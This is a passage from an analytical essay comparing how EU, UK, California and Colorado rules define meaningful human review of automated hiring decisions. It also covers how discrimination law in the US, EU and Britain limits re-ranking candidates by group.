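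Article 14 also gives the applicant no right to a review. Another article lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that harmed them, but anyone who wants a person to reconsider the decision must rely on the GDPR or national law. The EU has postponed these high-risk rules for hiring, credit and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

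The UK inherited Article 22 and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling. Ranking applicants by predicted suitability is profiling, so this factor counts against an employer whose recruiter sees little besides the ranking.

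The Act also lets organisations automate significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, unless they use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. Organisations that do this must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The dispute about meaningful involvement is therefore mostly about whether applicants get these safeguards, and less about whether the employer may use the software at all.

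The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, offers a practical test in *Meaningful human involvement*. Involvement is meaningful if a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who only applies the system's result does not count. Most employers the ICO looked at believed that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones. If so, their rejected applicants were probably not getting the safeguards for such decisions.

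### California's exemption

California's new rules take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, human involvement requires that the reviewer understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it with any other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently as a result. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise states on a slide in *Algorithmic Bosses* that rubber-stamping does not count.

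If a reviewer meets the test, the employer owes applicants nothing under these rules. It does not have to notify them, before using the system, of matters such as how the technology works and what the human's role is, or tell them on request what output the system produced about them. Many smaller employers are exempt anyway, because the rules apply only to businesses with about $28 million in annual revenue, data on 100,000 consumers or households, or a business model built on selling personal information.

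California also requires businesses that do automate decisions to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. But it makes an exception for a tool that an employer uses solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, provided that the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant may therefore have no right to a human review, either because a recruiter was properly involved and the rules do not apply, or because no recruiter was involved but the exception covers the tool.

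### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies to decisions from the same day as California's rules. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about matters such as employment, education, housing, credit or public benefits. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The statute expressly includes ranking and scoring among the ways it can do so. Small organisations and nonprofits are not exempt.

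The state's attorney general adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text but notes that the rules still had to become final. If an employer reviews a software-generated rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person before or during a decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the result.

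The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that whoever decided independently analysed substantial information apart from the output, and had the authority, expertise and time to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence of the interviews and the review of work samples can probably rebut it. The employer has no such defence if the manager hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else.

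An employer can point to a decision that differed from the system's output as evidence of human review. This evidence is problematic because a cautious employer could produce it by overruling a few rankings each season, whether or not they were wrong. The employer would do better to have recruiters record a verdict before they see the score, because the dated record would show that they had formed an independent view.

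If the employer cannot rebut the presumption, each rejected applicant must receive a plain account of the decision and the software's role within 30 days. They can then have wrong personal data corrected, though not a score or prediction, and ask for meaningful human review. The statute defines this more fully than the European laws do. The reviewer must

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision,
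- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- have training for the task,
- not default to the system's output, and
- know the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

Under the adopted rules, the employer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist. Since applicants may wait 30 days to hear about their rights, a review could end 75 days after the rejection, or later if the applicant doesn't ask right away. Most employers will have filled the vacancy by then, unless they have held back some interview places.

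The right also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

The definition of a covered tool also has a gap. The statute excludes software that only summarises or organises information for human review, without producing a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. A vendor could replace its scores with a written summary of each CV. A flattering summary might sway a recruiter as much as a high score, but it would be much harder to show that the software had made an inference.

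### What the two states encourage

Suppose the employer's recruiters look at all 620 rejected files for three minutes each, which takes 31 hours. California's rules might then not apply to the employer. In Colorado, the review might rebut the presumption, but only if the employer can show that three minutes was enough time and that recruiters looked beyond the score. If the rebuttal fails and one in ten of the rejected applicants asks for a review, 62 reviews of half an hour each would take another 31 hours.

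Both states therefore reward genuine review, but they differ when it is unclear whether a review was genuine. California's definition gives an employer a reason to appoint a reviewer and describe the job well, while Colorado's gives it a reason to keep records. Colorado's approach makes more sense because the employer, unlike the applicant, knows how long its recruiters spent on each file.

Enforcement of Colorado's law is modest, however. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and applicants get no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company that breaks the rules usually gets 60 days to fix the violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. For the first budget year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need less than half of one full-time employee.

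Enforcement is also on hold because of a lawsuit. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI challenged the state's earlier AI law in April 2026. Staney writes that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Lowenstein's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* adds that a Trump administration executive order against state AI laws has complicated matters further.

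### Objections from business and civil society

In October, the draft applied the presumption to any output that the decision-maker had reviewed and that matched the outcome. Commenting that month for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this "conflates correlation with causation", since a trained reviewer may reach the same answer independently. He feared that employers would lose their incentive to have people review anything.

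The first point is sound, because agreement alone is weak evidence of influence. The recruiter from the earlier example accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants. If that recruiter never saw the ranking and made mistakes unrelated to the software's, the two would still agree about roughly 710 of the 1,000 applicants. But under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption applies whenever the employer reviewed the output, whether or not they agreed with it. That makes it broader than the presumption the Chamber disliked.

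The fear about incentives is less convincing, because independent review rebuts the presumption. Only a quick look at the list loses its value. Crenshaw also said the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the output. That omits the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output, which are the hardest requirements to meet.

Businesses had a better case on timing. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups complained about the tight schedule and conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules, or a grace period or staged deadlines instead. Employers got six weeks from the rules' adoption to their start date. The attorney general's office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations",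 but, as Crenshaw noted, that promise does not bind it later.

Civil-society groups thought the draft was too weak. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, welcomed the rules as a step forward, but joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in warning that some provisions would let companies evade their responsibilities. In a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can raise a serious objection. An applicant who knows only that the system used "employment history", for example, cannot tell the reviewer that it missed two years of it. Thornhill also wants companies to record what their reviewers considered.

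### Who may move a candidate up the list

A reviewer's authority to change a result does not allow them to change it because of an applicant's group. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring score counts as such a test, the ban rules out separate cut-offs for men and women, which Hardt and colleagues' method may need. It may also rule out *FA\*IR*, which moves protected candidates above others with higher scores.

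Doing the same thing by hand is no safer legally. The recruiter who gave 12 places to group A and 8 to group B to keep their shares proportionate would probably have discriminated unlawfully if the groups were races or sexes.

American law gives employers more freedom to change a selection process before anyone has a score than afterward. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had no strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for discrimination. But the Court accepted that an employer designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. An employer can therefore replace a biased target, drop an experience requirement that the job does not need, or advertise more widely.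 Courts have not settled how far a developer may use race or sex in training a model to narrow the gaps between groups.

European law allows a limited preference for the under-represented sex when choosing between candidates. The Court of Justice held in *Marschall* (1997) that a public employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, as long as it considers each candidate individually and his circumstances can override the preference. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex.

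Britain's Equality Act has a similar tie-break for candidates who are "as qualified as" each other, but forbids a policy of favouring one group. A re-ranking rule in software looks very much like such a policy. A recruiter who compares two particular people is more likely to be within the law, but only if the two really are equally qualified. Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who had passed its assessment as equally qualified, then favoured some because of protected characteristics. In 2019, an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against a white heterosexual man. An employer that wants to treat scores of 0.80 and 0.79 as a tie should therefore have evidence that the gap doesn't reflect a difference in qualification.

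American employers can best narrow a gap when they design the system, while British and European employers can also let a person break a genuine tie. No employer in these jurisdictions can simply tell its reviewers to move 72 interviews from one sex or ethnic group to another.

### Federal policy on disparate impact

The other half of American discrimination law concerns practices that treat everyone alike but exclude one group more often, which lawyers call disparate impact. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it, unless the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative that would serve equally well. The four-fifths rule is a rough screen for such claims.

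In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies, as far as the law allows, to stop using disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about job discrimination, then decided to close pending complaints that relied on it. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue, and many states have their own laws. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in 2025 let a claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 who say that Workday's screening software disadvantaged them. The risk of private lawsuits still gives employers a reason to measure gaps between groups, even though federal agencies are now less likely to act against an employer that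 leaves a gap alone. The agencies may be more likely to act against an employer that closes a gap by favouring a group.

Colorado's statute leaves these discrimination claims intact. Neither using software nor complying with the new rules is a defence. Courts must divide the fault between vendor and employer, and a contract generally cannot protect either from liability for its own discrimination. This makes it harder for each to blame the other, but it does not stop an employer from disciplining the recruiter.

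### Review without a fairness metric

None of these laws specifies which fairness metric a reviewer should apply to a ranking. The AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it does not specify whether selection rates or error rates should be equal across groups. Under EU discrimination law, a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it, but the law sets no numerical limit. New York City comes closer to specifying a metric, since its bias audits must report the ratio between groups' selection rates, but the city sets no pass mark.

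A 2024 Colorado law created protections against algorithmic discrimination, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains, but a 2026 statute repealed them before they took effect. The new statute mainly requires notices, records, corrections and reviews, and leaves discrimination to other laws. A reviewer must look at the primary evidence about the applicant who requested the review, but does not have to check whether the system shortlists groups at different rates, such as 50% of one and 20% of another.
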